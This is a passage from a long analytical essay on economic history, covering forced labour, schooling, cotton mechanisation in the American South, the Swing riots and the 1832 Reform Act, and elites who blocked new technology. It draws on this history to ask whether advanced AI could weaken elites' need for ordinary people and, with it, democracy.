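AI would lower both $V$ and $\bar u$, the opposite of a plague's effect. If machines could do the work more cheaply, $V$ would fall and employers would have less reason to force anyone to work. If machines could do it in every industry, $\bar u$ would fall too, and people would accept much worse terms. Nobody would hire or coerce a worker who produced less than the cost of feeding him. The model gives a reason to expect less forced labour, but it does not cover whether people without work would eat or vote. It also covers only force used to extract work, and a ruler may want to stop people from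 organising even if he has no use for their labour.

### Skill and schools

Coercion is a poor way to get skilled work. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, coerced workers avoid learning skills that would make them more valuable to their current employer, because he would then coerce them more. Industrialists who needed workers able to read instructions and maintain machinery had a reason to pay for schools.

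Oded Galor and Omer Moav make this argument in *Das Human-Kapital* (2006). They start from the fact that machines and skills make each other more productive. If $K$ is the stock of machines and buildings, $H$ is the total skill of the workforce and $\alpha$ is again capital's share of income, output is proportional to $K^{\alpha}H^{1-\alpha}$. The return on capital is then proportional to

$$\alpha\left(\frac{H}{K}\right)^{1-\alpha}$$

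As owners add machines, their return falls unless workers' skill keeps up. With $\alpha$ at one third, doubling the workforce's skill raises the return by about 59%. But poor families could not borrow to educate their children, and a firm that paid for a worker's lessons might lose the worker to a competitor. Owners as a class could therefore profit from tax-funded schools, even though they paid part of the tax. Galor and Moav think this incentive did more than the threat of revolution to end the old division between capitalists and workers.

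Their evidence comes mainly from England. About 40% of ten-year-olds went to school in 1870, and nearly all did by 1900. During those years, manufacturers complained to official inquiries that foreign rivals had better-trained workers. Galor and Moav also found that members of parliament from counties whose industries used more skilled labour were more likely to vote for the Education Act of 1902, which created publicly funded secondary schools.

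That is a fairly direct test of whether economic interest mattered, but religion and party decided many votes. The Act also gave local tax money to Anglican and Catholic schools, which Nonconformist Protestants fiercely opposed. Not every government built schools to serve industry. Prussia made primary schooling compulsory in 1763, when it had few factories, and rulers could value schools for teaching obedience.

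If employers' need for skilled workers helped build public schools, AI could weaken employers' support for them, because a company could get more skill by running more copies of a model. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, expects a conflict over this. AI companies that hire few people may resist paying for broad education and health programmes, while voters with no chance of a well-paid AI job may ask for money instead of training.

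### Cotton in the American South

The mechanisation of cotton is probably the closest historical case to AI, because machines took over most of the work for which a powerful elite had controlled a whole population. After slavery ended, planters in the US South still needed many people to tend and pick cotton, and supervising them all was expensive. *Paternalism in Agricultural Labor Contracts in the U.S. South* (Alston and Ferrie, 1993) describes an unwritten contract in which workers gave faithful service in return for benefits other than cash. Their book (Alston and Ferrie, 1999) identifies protection from violence as the most important of these benefits.

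The protection was valuable because Black southerners had so few rights. Kousser points out in his review, *Southern Paternalism and the American Welfare State*, that workers needed patrons to shield them from laws and customs that the patrons' own class upheld. A planter who could get a worker out of jail stood to gain from a sheriff who made arrests readily. The South thus depended heavily on Black labour for decades while denying most Black people the vote.

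Federal welfare threatened the arrangement, since a worker with a government pension would need the planter less. *Labor Costs, Paternalism, and Loyalty in Southern Agriculture* (Alston and Ferrie, 1985) uses this to explain why southern legislators resisted parts of the welfare state in the 1930s. The Social Security Act of 1935 excluded farm workers from both old-age and unemployment insurance. Southern states could keep payments low in programs where states controlled them. In 1934, aid to mothers averaged $19.68 per recipient in the southern states that paid it and $25.82 elsewhere.

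Alston and Ferrie do not rule out racism, the obvious alternative explanation. But they note that the exclusion also hit white farm workers, and that southern politicians did not try to exempt them, although they had tried to exempt whites when restricting the vote. Planters also welcomed federal farm subsidies, which local landowners largely controlled. Treasury officials had a more innocent reason for excluding farm workers, because their contributions would be difficult to collect. But workers could have collected stamps in a book, as British farm workers began to do in 1936.

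Machines that picked cotton well went into commercial production in 1948. The owners of one Arkansas plantation told Alston and Ferrie that in the early 1960s they had mechanised almost everything in about a year and cut their workforce from 10,000 to 100. Planters then had little reason to oppose welfare, and some reason to want the government to support people they no longer employed. In 1964, southern-dominated congressional committees approved both the Food Stamp Act and the Economic Opportunity Act, a central part of President Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty.

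The timing fits the theory, but the civil rights movement and a more liberal Congress arrived in the same years. The new generosity also had limits. Ballantyne, in *Moderate Southern Senators, Hunger, and Welfare*, finds that southern politicians often accepted welfare on condition that local officials controlled it. Counties could decline to offer food stamps, and families had to buy them, which many people without a regular cash income could not do. In 1969, eight of 24 southern senators voted for a more generous programme, and seven of the eight came from outside the Deep South.

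### What happened to the cotton workers

Millions of people left the cotton fields after the Second World War. Economists disagree about whether machines pushed them out or better jobs drew them away. Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev attributed 79% of the fall in hand-picking to higher factory wages and 21% to machines. Holley (2000) likewise argues in *The Second Great Emancipation* that workers in the Mississippi Delta region left before planters mechanised.

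Grove and Heinicke (2003), in *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, point out a problem with that account. If workers had mainly left for better jobs, planters should have had to pay the remaining pickers more, yet real pay for picking fell by 31% between 1949 and 1964. Using better data from twelve states, they estimated that cheaper machines explained 47 to 65% of the decline in hand picking in three of their four calculations and 10% in the fourth. Higher wages outside farming explained little except in the fourth calculation. Federal programmes that paid farmers to plant less cotton also eliminated a lot of work.

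The federal government subsidised the machines but rejected requests to retrain or relocate the workers. Mae Bertha Carter, a cotton worker whom Grove and Heinicke quote, remembered the arrival of the machines as "the time we was told to leave the farm." In *The Man Don't Need Me Anymore*, the historian Greta de Jong describes southern welfare and development policies that encouraged Black people to leave and, she argues, had forced out hundreds of thousands by the mid-1960s. Civil rights activists also faced economic reprisals, and planters could more easily evict activists they didn't need for the harvest.

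The planters no longer needed their workers' labor, just as those workers were becoming a growing political threat. Black residents were close to winning power in many plantation counties, and one way to prevent that was to make them move. A ruler with advanced AI might likewise have no use for people's work and still worry about how they would vote.

Even so, when elites depended less on cotton workers, they also had one less reason to repress them. Feigenbaum, Mazumder and Smith (2020), in *When Coercive Economies Fail*, found evidence of this in an earlier shock. Between 1892 and 1922 the boll weevil, a beetle that destroys cotton, spread across the South, carried largely by the wind. Feigenbaum and colleagues compared counties before and after it arrived, expecting the largest effects where farmers grew the most cotton. After the weevil arrived, an average county had about 0.04 fewer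 lynchings a year, a drop roughly equal to the average rate in the whole sample. The decline became clear only after about five years. Fewer Black children worked, and more Black farmers owned their land.

The effect on voting took longer to appear and is less certain. In a county with a typical amount of cotton, each extra year of exposure to the beetle was associated with a Black voter registration rate about half a percentage point higher in the late 1950s. Politics changed less than daily life. Elections became no more competitive, and southern members of Congress became even less supportive of civil rights. Another study found that Georgia counties imprisoned more Black people after the beetle arrived, so imprisonment may have replaced some of the earlier repression.

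Feigenbaum and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to migration. Because Black workers could leave for the North, white employers who wanted some of them to stay had a reason to reduce the violence. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's terms, the beetle lowered $V$ while northern factories kept $\bar u$ high. Those who left also gained the vote in most northern states. If AI lowered the value of work everywhere, people could not move to places where their work was worth more, as Black southerners did when they moved to Chicago and Detroit.

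The main limit on all these cases is that the people in them were still useful to somebody, even if their local elite did not need them. This was true of survivors of the Black Death, English schoolchildren and southern cotton workers. English farm labourers who lost winter work to threshing machines had fewer alternatives nearby, but the country still needed them at harvest. The cases can therefore show what happens when one group of employers needs people less, but not what happens when every employer does. They do give some reason to think that a change across all employers would matter more than the local evidence implies.

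The South after 1965 also shows how much a legal right can achieve once people can use it. Wright (2020), in *Voting Rights, Deindustrialization, and Republican Ascendancy in the South*, finds that the Voting Rights Act brought economic gains to both Black and white southerners. It also produced about 25 years of two-party competition, with strong coalitions of Black and white voters in one of the parties. This happened even though planters' need for labour was falling. But the federal government had to enforce the Act against unwilling local governments, and in Wright's account the loss of factory jobs later helped to break up the coalitions.

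### AI, inequality and rich democracies

Boix asks whether established democracies could survive AI's effect on work. In his theory, people accept elections when they expect to gain more from them than from a dictatorship, after counting the cost of imposing one. As in Acemoglu and Robinson's models, inequality makes the rich less willing to accept elections. Higher average income makes them more willing, since losing part of a large fortune hurts less. They also have less to fear from voters if they can move their wealth abroad, and Boix thinks digital know-how is easy to move. (Data centres are not.)

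Boix considers two futures. Under quasi-automation, which in 2021 he thought more likely, AI replaces everyone except highly skilled workers. Under full automation, it replaces highly skilled workers too, and only owners of capital gain. He is fairly optimistic about rich democracies in either case, because politicians who ignore the people left worse off risk losing elections. He worries more about poorer countries. If robots make cheap labour unimportant, companies may move factories back to rich countries, and poorer ones would lose the jobs and growth that might have supported democracy.

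His optimism rests partly on history. Of 69 democracies that collapsed between 1800 and 2007, half had incomes below $2,500 per person and none had more than $10,000, in 1996 dollars. But in 2018 V-Dem, a research project that rates political systems, stopped classifying Hungary as a democracy, although its income per person was well above that $10,000 level. The rich democracies in the historical data, like those with oil, still needed most of their people to work.

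Boix's claim that rich owners mind taxes less also conflicts with the model of automation and repression, in which owners eventually prefer a coup. In that model, owners value their millionth dollar as much as their first, so the amount they stand to lose to taxes grows with their wealth. If owners value extra money less as they get richer, as most people seem to, they would have less reason to risk a coup, though some might still care a great deal about control.

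Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, think inequality would damage the elections that Boix relies on. They describe a feedback loop in which AI raises inequality, rich people gain more influence over politics, and the weakened democracy can do less to reduce inequality. A sudden loss of jobs could speed this up. They propose strengthening unions, limiting the political influence of money and steering AI towards helping workers. These measures would have to come early, since each turn of the loop would make them harder to pass.

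Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, also warns about mass unemployment. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can.) He notes that German unemployment was just over 30% in 1933, when Hitler took power, and that trust in political institutions fell in Portugal, Greece and Spain as unemployment rose after the eurozone crisis. But unemployment in the United States was about 25% in 1933, and its democracy survived. Unemployment strains democracies, and how they respond depends partly on their institutions and leaders.

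The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Boix agrees that elections can correct the damage only if wealthy donors have not captured the politicians. He reports that the richest 0.01% of American households supplied 10 to 15% of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s and 40% in 2012. Much therefore depends on whether voters secure taxes and limits on political spending before the gains from AI become concentrated.

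Labour's share of income has been falling since well before modern AI. Boix cites estimates that it fell in the United States from about 64% in the postwar decades to 58% after the mid-1980s, and by 5 percentage points across 59 countries between 1975 and 2013. In American industries that do a lot of research, it fell from 80% in the mid-1970s to 60% in 2011. Employees' pay and benefits have been about half of US gross domestic income in recent years. That figure excludes the income of the self-employed, which many estimates of labour's share include, so it is not directly comparable with the 58%.

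Labour's share is also an imperfect measure of how much employers depend on workers. It records what employers pay workers, which can be much less than employers would lose without them. Cotton planters paid their pickers very little but could not have brought in a crop without them. When American dockworkers went on strike in 2024, they failed to win a complete ban on automation but won protections against fully automated equipment. They could bargain for those protections because the ports still needed them.

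## Threshing machines, riots and the vote in England

English farm labourers in 1830 had less bargaining power than those dockworkers, because machines were taking over the threshing that had kept them in work through the winter. They smashed the machines and set fire to hayricks. Less than two years later, Parliament passed the Great Reform Act. The Act did not give the labourers the vote, but it was the first of the laws that gradually extended the vote to all British adults. Researchers have studied almost every step from the machines to the Act, so the case offers a rare chance to see whether unrest over a labour-saving technology changed who held power.

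### Machine-breaking before 1830

From 1811 to 1816, textile workers known as Luddites, after the imaginary leader Ned Ludd, broke knitting frames in the Midlands, cloth-finishing machines in Yorkshire and power looms in Lancashire. The government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected counties. Parliament did not change voting rights during these years, but it made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and in January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men for Luddite offences.

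In *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2021) counted how often British newspapers mentioned riots and parliamentary reform from 1750 onwards. In the eighty years before the reform crisis, mentions of reform did not rise with mentions of riots. If fear of riots had been enough to make the elite share power, they would probably have done so earlier.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

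Labourers threshed by hand, using a wooden flail to separate grain from straw. A threshing machine needed far fewer workers. In *Rage against the Machines* (2020), the economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth used newspaper advertisements for farms, which often listed the equipment, to trace the spread of the machines. Parishes where the advertisements listed threshing machines were more likely to riot in 1830.

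Places with more discontent might have acquired more machines for some unrelated reason, so Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by their soil. Heavy soil suits wheat, and the machines worked best on wheat, but soil should not affect rioting in any other way. Parishes with more heavy soil had more machines and more riots. The machines caused less unrest where labourers could find other work, and more where enclosure (the fencing-off of common land) had already made them poorer.

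Soil is an imperfect test, because wheat-growing areas differed in other ways too. In the online appendix to a 2024 article, the political scientist Sebastian Saiegh compares the cereal-growing south-east with the rest of England. South-eastern counties had an average of 32 threshing machines, against 17 elsewhere. But they also spent almost twice as much per person on poor relief, and they had seen far more labour riots between 1793 and 1822.

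The riots began in Sevenoaks, Kent, in August 1830, peaked in November and ended the following spring. People called them the Swing riots because many of the threatening letters sent to farmers carried the name of Captain Swing, an imaginary leader. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) uses a list of 2,818 incidents and reports that a royal commission in 1834 blamed low wages and unemployment for 300 of 410 cases, and agitators or beer shops for the rest.

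Poverty did not always lead to riots. *Structural factors or contagion?* (Aidt and Leon, 2018) found that people's capacity to organise mattered, as did the type of farming. *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action* (Leon-Ablan, Aidt and Satchell, 2021) found that news of the riots travelled through personal and trade contacts, and that local organisers helped the riots spread. If the government had been able to identify those organisers in August, there might have been far fewer riots in November, even with just as many labourers out of work.

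### Punishment

At first the Tory government left landowners to protect themselves. The home secretary, Sir Robert Peel, told magistrates to enrol special constables and revive the yeomanry, a part-time volunteer cavalry. The government fell in mid-November, and the Whigs, who had long favoured parliamentary reform, took over. They used troops and special courts to put down the riots, and the Tories tacitly supported this.

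The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé counted 1,976 people tried in 34 counties. Courts condemned 252 to death, but the authorities hanged only 19 and commuted most of the other sentences to transportation. In all, 505 people were sentenced to transportation, and 481 of them sailed for Australia. Another 644 went to prison.

### A majority of one

Before 1832, at most 3% of the English population could vote. In many constituencies a patron, usually a large landowner, effectively chose the members of parliament. Most of the medieval port of Dunwich had fallen into the sea, but its remaining 232 inhabitants still had two members, while Manchester had none. The Whig prime minister, Earl Grey, wanted to move seats from places like Dunwich to the counties and the growing cities. He also wanted to give the vote to more property owners, including town householders whose property was worth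 at least £10 a year.

On 22 March 1831 the reform bill passed an important vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301. Aidt and Franck's *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019) examines how 466 English members voted, to compare three possible motives: fear of revolution, public opinion and self-interest. For each member, it measures how many people had joined violent or peaceful protests in his county since 1828, how many petitions his constituency had sent about reform, and whether the bill would benefit his area. Party was by far the best predictor of a member's vote, but 45 English members voted against their party.

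Violence in the countryside made no measurable difference to members' support for the bill. Many members spent the winter in London and would not have seen a burning hayrick. Violence in towns seemed to matter more. A member was 24 percentage points more likely to support the bill for every extra 10,000 participants in his county, compared with 2.5 points for every extra 10,000 people at peaceful meetings and protests about reform. However, when Aidt and Franck tested these influences together, only the peaceful protests and the petitions remained statistically significant.

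Aidt and Franck conclude that public opinion mattered more than fear. The two are hard to separate, though, because a peaceful crowd of thousands also shows how many people might join a violent one. With a majority of one, anything that changed two members' minds could have decided the result. Aidt and Franck estimate that urban violence, petitions and self-interest could each have done so.

### Did the riots decide the 1831 election?

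Grey thought one vote was too thin a majority and asked the king for a new election, which became close to a referendum on reform. Reformers increased their share of English seats from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in the spring of 1831.

Aidt and Franck tested whether the riots contributed to the reformers' share of seats. They counted the incidents within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies, an average of 9.5 per constituency, and estimated the effect in three ways.

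| Method | Estimated effect on reformers' share of seats |
|---|---|
| Adjust for past voting, patronage, occupations and other differences | 0.47 points for each riot |
| Match similar constituencies with and without several riots | About 14 points where there was more than one riot |
| Use walking time from Sevenoaks to predict the number of riots | 2.53 points for each riot |

The third method uses the riots' spread outwards from Kent. Places farther from Kent had fewer riots, and Aidt and Franck argue that, after adjusting for other factors, distance was not otherwise connected with support for reform.

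Aidt and Franck also checked whether riots had broken out in places that already leaned towards the Whigs. Nearby Swing riots did not predict the results of the 1826, 1830 or 1835 elections. Riots 50 to 75 km away had no clear effect on the 1831 result, so voters seem to have responded to riots near them. They suggest that these voters and patrons feared urban radicals would join forces with the labourers, and hoped a limited reform would keep the middle class out of such an alliance.

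The size of the effect is less certain. Aidt and Franck say the first and most cautious estimate explains about half of the reformers' gains, but 9.5 riots at 0.47 points each come to about 4.5 points, only a third of the 13.7-point rise. The other two methods explain most or all of the rise, and on that basis Aidt and Franck conclude that the Whigs would not have won their majority without the riots.

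*Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization* (Saiegh, 2024) disputes this conclusion. Saiegh argues that the third method gives such a large effect because it assumes every extra riot matters equally and all constituencies respond alike. In his appendix, he also finds that riots had a clear effect only in the 127 seats where no sitting member was standing again. In the other 362 seats, the effect was small and could have been due to chance.

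Another problem with the third method is that its 244 constituencies provide much less evidence than 244 independent observations would, because constituencies in the same county are almost equally far from Sevenoaks. When Saiegh allows for this in the simplest version of the calculation, the range of plausible effects includes zero.

Saiegh's main estimates are that the riots could have changed 23 to 30 seats. Each seat that changes sides shifts the government's majority by two, so on these estimates the majority would have been 46 to 60 votes smaller without the riots. In the 42 Commons votes on reform that he examined, the government won by an average of 96.5 votes. His highest estimate, 46 seats, would have reduced that margin by 92, still leaving the government slightly ahead on average.

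With 46 fewer seats, however, the average majority would have been only four or five votes. Grey had called an election because he didn't think a tiny majority could get the bill past the House of Lords. The Lords rejected it in October 1831 anyway. They gave way the following year only after riots in the cities and a promise from the king to create new lords if necessary. A weaker majority might have made that promise harder to get. The earlier riots probably helped the reformers win some seats, but there isn't enough evidence to show that reform depended on those riots.

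### Paying for police

Landowners near the riots may have had a more practical reason to support reform than fear of revolution. They were paying for their own protection, and according to Cox and colleagues, spending on the yeomanry roughly tripled in 1831.

A professional police force would have spread the cost among all taxpayers. But England's elite had long refused to create one outside London, because they thought the king would use it against them. The king could spend part of the government's income without asking Parliament, and he and his allies among the lords controlled many seats in the Commons. In the published version of their paper, Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2023) argue that the Whigs addressed this in stages. They put civil spending under Parliament's control in 1831, made elections more independent of the king and his allies in 1832, and gave towns elected councils in 1835.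 Taxpayers could then trust that their own representatives would control any police they paid for.

The 1835 law also required those towns to set up police forces. In 81 towns that did so in 1836, police took up 23% of all spending the next year. According to the 2021 draft, towns with an average number of Swing rioters nearby spent about 77% more per person on police than towns with none. Cox and colleagues take this as evidence against the fear theory, since the Reform Act should already have removed the threat of revolution.

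That last step is doubtful. The Act gave the labourers nothing, so their neighbours had as much reason to fear them in 1837 as in 1831. It is also unclear how many voters in 1831 expected reform to bring them police, because the Whigs announced their plans only that December. But the police forces did exist, and a wider electorate helped to pay for them, which fits poorly with any account in which an elite shares power instead of using force.

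Britain's elite needed middle-class money to police the poor, which gave them another reason to want the public's cooperation. If AI software and drones made policing very cheap, a ruler would not need to offer anyone a vote in return for paying for it.

### Revolutions in neighbouring countries

We can't tell from a single reform whether fear of revolution usually led to wider voting rights. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen tested the idea across Europe from 1820 to 1938. Unrest at home is a poor measure of the threat, because a government's own decisions about reform can cause or prevent it. They therefore measured the threat by revolutions in other countries, from which both rulers and would-be rebels could learn what was possible.

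The main result in Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* is that a revolution somewhere in Europe raised the odds of voting reform in neighbouring countries by 75%. For example, a 4% chance of reform in a given year would rise to about 7%. The link was stronger between countries that were close together or shared a language.

This evidence supports the general theory better than the English election does, because it covers many reforms. But a foreign revolution can spread hope as well as fear. News of the French revolution of July 1830 may have frightened some English landowners and persuaded others that reform was right or overdue. A shared language would help spread both the fear and the hope.

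Bond markets offer a more direct measure of fear, because a revolution might have made British government bonds worthless. Aditya Dasgupta and Daniel Ziblatt found that investors demanded higher returns on these bonds in the months before the Reform Act and lower returns immediately afterwards. They attribute this to fear of revolution. Cox and Saiegh (2022) disagree in *Suffrage Reform and Financial Volatility*. After allowing for events in foreign markets, they found that bond prices were no more volatile than in normal times. They think speculators were reacting to revolutions abroad and unstable governments at home.

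### Fear, party advantage and a divided elite

Grey told the House of Lords in November 1830 that he wanted reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution." This is strong evidence that fear was at least a respectable argument, though it was not the most common one. In the parliamentary speeches on reform that Cox and colleagues analysed, typically fewer than 10% mentioned disorder, while more than 20% mentioned the excessive influence of the king and the great landowners. Politicians may not have wanted to admit they were afraid, so the count probably understates how much fear mattered.

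Party advantage is another explanation. The Whigs expected the property owners who gained the vote to support them. They also took the vote away from many poor people who did not live in the town where they voted, and most poor voters had supported the Tories. Cox and colleagues point out that electorates shrank in a third of the boroughs that kept their seats. A government that wanted only to calm the poor would have been unlikely to take votes away from them. But members whose boroughs the bill would abolish were no more likely to oppose it in March 1831 than others of the same party, which suggests that members did not vote only to protect their own seats.

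Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, offer a third explanation, in which most of the elite gains from a wider vote even if nobody threatens a revolution. With few voters, politicians can win by giving favours to just over half of them. The rest of the elite gets nothing, and useful public works go unbuilt.

Suppose, for example, that 100 people have the vote and the government has £100 to spend. A politician can promise £1.96 each to 51 voters and win. Spending the money on clean water would be worth £1.50 to each person, but those 51 prefer the cash. Now give another 100 people the vote. The politician needs 101 supporters and can offer each only 99p, so clean water becomes the better promise. Each member of the old elite now gets water worth £1.50, instead of an average of £1 and the risk of getting nothing.

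This follows the logic of selectorate theory, except that the elite chooses to increase the number of supporters a politician needs. The explanation is weak on timing for 1832. Cox and colleagues note that public health spending began to grow only decades later, whereas police spending rose almost at once.

Lizzeri and Persico's argument is also one of the few that could still hold if AI made ordinary people unnecessary. Members of a divided elite might still want a large electorate to stop their rivals from using the state to enrich themselves. But this would require that politicians still need votes to win office and that the elite want the same public goods as everyone else. People who could buy private clinics, guards and clean water would have less reason to share power to get better public services.

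### Repression and concession together

No single factor explains why reform followed the Swing riots but not the Luddite attacks. One important difference was that a party committed to reform came to power in 1830. The riots made the old order look expensive or dangerous to some landowners, which gave that party an opportunity. Middle-class campaigners supplied petitions, crowds and, later, taxes. In 1812 the governing Tories opposed reform, so there was no reforming government for the Luddites' violence to help.

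In formal models, an elite usually chooses between repression and concession, but Grey's government used both, on different people. It transported labourers to Australia while offering the vote to some of the farmers who employed them. The 1832 Reform Act raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%. The labourers' riots may have helped people with property win the vote, but most farm labourers did not get it until 1884.

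If Grey's government could have contained unrest easily, threshing machines would still have taken the labourers' winter work, and the labourers would have been just as angry. But their unrest would not have led the elite to reform. A landowner who could easily stop every fire would have had no reason to fear an alliance between labourers and radicals, or to accept a wider electorate in exchange for police.

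Petitions and party rivalry could have produced a reform bill even without riots. But they worked in 1831 because members of parliament had to win elections and the government allowed people to meet and complain. A ruler who could easily prevent riots could probably prevent large meetings too. Whether he did so would depend more on rivals within the elite, and on what they believed was right, than on anything the labourers could threaten.

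## Elites who blocked, licensed or adopted a technology

England's landowners let threshing machines spread, and some had their hayricks burned in retaliation. Several rulers on the Continent were more cautious and refused inventions that would have made their countries richer. Their reasons are relevant to AI because people in power have to want a technology before they can use it to stop depending on the public.

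### Why an elite would refuse to get richer

Acemoglu and Robinson's *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006) attributes these refusals to the political replacement effect, in which an elite blocks a new technology for fear that it will make the elite easier to remove from power. In their view, lost income alone is a poor reason to block an invention, because an elite sure of staying in power could let others use it and tax their profits. If the elite expected to lose power, it couldn't count on those taxes, and nobody could credibly promise to compensate it afterwards.

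New technology can weaken a ruler by enriching a rival group, as factories enriched industrialists. It can also change where revolts are likely. A government stations troops in regions that it knows tend to rebel, but new industries create new towns and grievances, so it no longer knows where troops will be needed.

In the model, a ruler lives on taxes and can adopt, free of charge, a technology that multiplies output by $\alpha$. Citizens see what he does and then decide whether to replace him. They know that any successor would adopt the technology, so a ruler who refuses it gives them a reason to get rid of him. But replacing a ruler has a cost, which varies with luck. As a share of output, it averages $\mu$ if he has adopted the technology and $\gamma\mu$ if he hasn't. The larger $\gamma$ is, the more safety he gives up by adopting it. He survives with probability $\tfrac12+\mu$ if he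 adopts the technology and $\tfrac12+\gamma\mu-(\alpha-1)$ if he refuses. As long as both figures lie between 0 and 1, he refuses when

$$\gamma>\alpha+\frac{3(\alpha-1)}{2\mu}$$

In the table's example, the technology raises output by 10% and $\gamma$ is 2. A ruler who keeps the old technology and is certain to survive has an expected revenue of 100.

| Ruler | $\mu$ | Survival if he adopts | Survival if he refuses | Expected revenue if he adopts | Expected revenue if he refuses |
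|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advantage over rivals | 0 | 50% | 40% | 55 | 40 |
| Partly entrenched | 0.2 | 70% | 80% | 77 | 80 |
| Fully entrenched | 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 110 | 100 |

A ruler with strong rivals adopts the technology because citizens would otherwise replace him with someone who will. A fully entrenched ruler also adopts it, because he keeps power either way and gains the extra revenue. A partly entrenched ruler refuses because he has an advantage over his rivals that he could lose by adopting it. Refusal is also more likely when power brings income that the technology wouldn't increase, such as the unpaid labour of serfs.

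A foreign threat can make the partly entrenched ruler adopt a technology he would otherwise refuse. Suppose an invader would leave him a 50% chance of keeping his throne if his country stayed backward and a 55% chance if it modernised. His expected revenue is then 42 if he adopts the technology and 40 if he refuses. But if $\mu$ were 0.3, he would still refuse.

### Railways and revolution

Acemoglu and Robinson's main cases come from the nineteenth century. In Russia, Count Kankrin, finance minister to Tsar Nicholas I, complained that railways encouraged "frequent and useless travel". The government also feared that factories would gather rebellious workers in the cities. By Acemoglu and Robinson's account, Russia built only one railway line during Nicholas's reign (1825–1855). After Russia lost the Crimean War, Nicholas's successor, Alexander II, freed the serfs and began building railways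 on a large scale. As the old elite had feared, industrial growth led to unrest, with a wave of strikes in 1902–3, and prepared the ground for the revolution of 1905.

The Austrian emperor Francis I refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". Austria got its first steam railway only after his death in 1835, and the government promoted industry vigorously only after the revolution of 1848. In his *Nobel Lecture* (2025), Acemoglu quotes Friedrich von Gentz, an adviser to the Austrian chancellor Metternich, on why the government did not want the masses to become prosperous and independent: "How could we otherwise rule over them?"

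British landowners dominated politics until about 1850 and mostly left industry alone. The House of Lords protected their interests, many of them had money in trade as well as land, and serfdom had ended long before. Prussia's landed nobles, the Junkers, were at first as hostile as the Austrians and opposed factories in the east for fear of socialism. They became less hostile after 1848, when they began to reach an understanding with the industrialists, and the constitution of 1871 let Prussian conservatives block most national laws they disliked. In the United States, politicians faced strong competition for votes, and governments subsidised railways.

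Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2011), however, point out in *Political Legitimacy and Technology Adoption* that Nicholas supported a railway to his family's summer resorts, which opened in 1837, and that in 1842 he overrode his ministers to order one from St Petersburg to Moscow. They also date the real change of policy to the 1880s, a quarter of a century after the Crimean War. Until then, officials delayed or rejected many of the industrialists' requests, including those for tariffs on iron.

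They argue that the tsar relied on landed nobles to police the peasants, collect taxes and staff the bureaucracy, so he could not risk ruining them. Hereditary landowners' share of seats on the State Council, a top layer of the bureaucracy, fell from 76% in 1854 to 38% in 1884. Once officials without estates could collect the taxes, industry no longer threatened the tsar's income. Both accounts may be partly right, with defeat making the tsar want railways for his troops and the change of officials removing the resistance to everything else. Manufacturing and mining grew by 4.2% a year from 1860 to 1873 and by 8.1% from 1888 to 1900, which looks more like a gradual change than a sudden reversal in either period.

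A more serious problem is that Acemoglu and Robinson have no independent measure of how secure each elite was. They count Germany's elite as secure and Austria's as threatened, although they note that the revolutions of 1848 were as intense in Germany as in Austria. They treat British landowners as secure in this paper, yet elsewhere they explain the Reform Act of 1832 by fear of revolution. Both can be true if landowners feared revolt but trusted gradual concessions to keep them in charge. But in their theory the most and least secure elites adopt technology and those in between refuse it, so a researcher who decides afterwards how secure an elite was can fit almost any outcome. They call for quantitative measures of political competition and of elites' attitudes, which would allow a proper test.

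### Guns and printing presses in the Ottoman Empire

The Ottoman Empire adopted firearms much faster than printing in Ottoman Turkish, a difference that a general hostility to Western inventions can't explain. The Ottomans encountered firearms in the 1380s, and within a few decades the Janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, were using them. By the mid-sixteenth century most Janissaries carried them. But no press in Istanbul published a book in Ottoman Turkish, which used Arabic script, until 1729, almost three centuries after Gutenberg.

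*The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) looks instead at the people who helped the sultan raise revenue. Soldiers conquered territory and collected taxes, and guns made them better at both while reducing the manpower needed for a given amount of force. Religious scholars helped by persuading Muslims that the sultan had a right to rule. In the sixteenth century, one chief jurisconsult, the empire's highest religious official, decided that a tithe, literally a tenth, could lawfully be as much as half the crop. The scholars' authority rested on teaching texts aloud, from person to person, and cheap books would have let people learn without them.

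Coşgel and colleagues express the ruler's choice in a formula. Let $\theta$ be output with the permitted uses of a technology, compared with 1 if he permits none, and let $g$ be its effect on his legitimacy. His revenue is proportional to

$$\theta e^{g\theta}$$

If $g$ is positive or only slightly negative, he permits every use. If $g$ is below −1, he bans the technology. In between, he permits uses up to $\theta=-1/g$. Suppose unrestricted printing would double output and $g$ is −0.8. Permitting all printing would cut his revenue by 10%, but permitting only enough to raise output by 25% would increase his revenue by 2%. He would therefore license printing and keep the most subversive uses illegal.

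The Ottomans restricted both printing and firearms. They let Jewish immigrants open a press in Istanbul in 1493 and Armenians open one in the 1560s, on condition that they did not print in Arabic characters. Provincial cavalrymen received firearms later than the Janissaries, partly because early guns were awkward to use on horseback and partly because the government wanted to keep weapons out of the countryside.

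European rulers had less reason to protect their clergy from the press. The Church had already lost much of its power to make kings legitimate, universities produced books outside its control, and a printer banned in one state could move to another.

On this account, the sultans permitted printing in Turkish in the eighteenth century because they needed the scholars less by then. A few families had come to dominate the top religious posts, and corruption had damaged the scholars' reputation. Provincial notables had taken over much of the tax collection, and their standing did not depend on controlling what people read. In 1726 Sultan Ahmed III gave İbrahim Müteferrika and a partner the exclusive right to print in Turkish. The licence excluded religious subjects, and a committee of scholars checked the texts. Military defeat explains the timing less well, since the Ottomans' failed siege of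 Vienna was in 1683, more than forty years earlier.

### Did the sultans ban printing at all?

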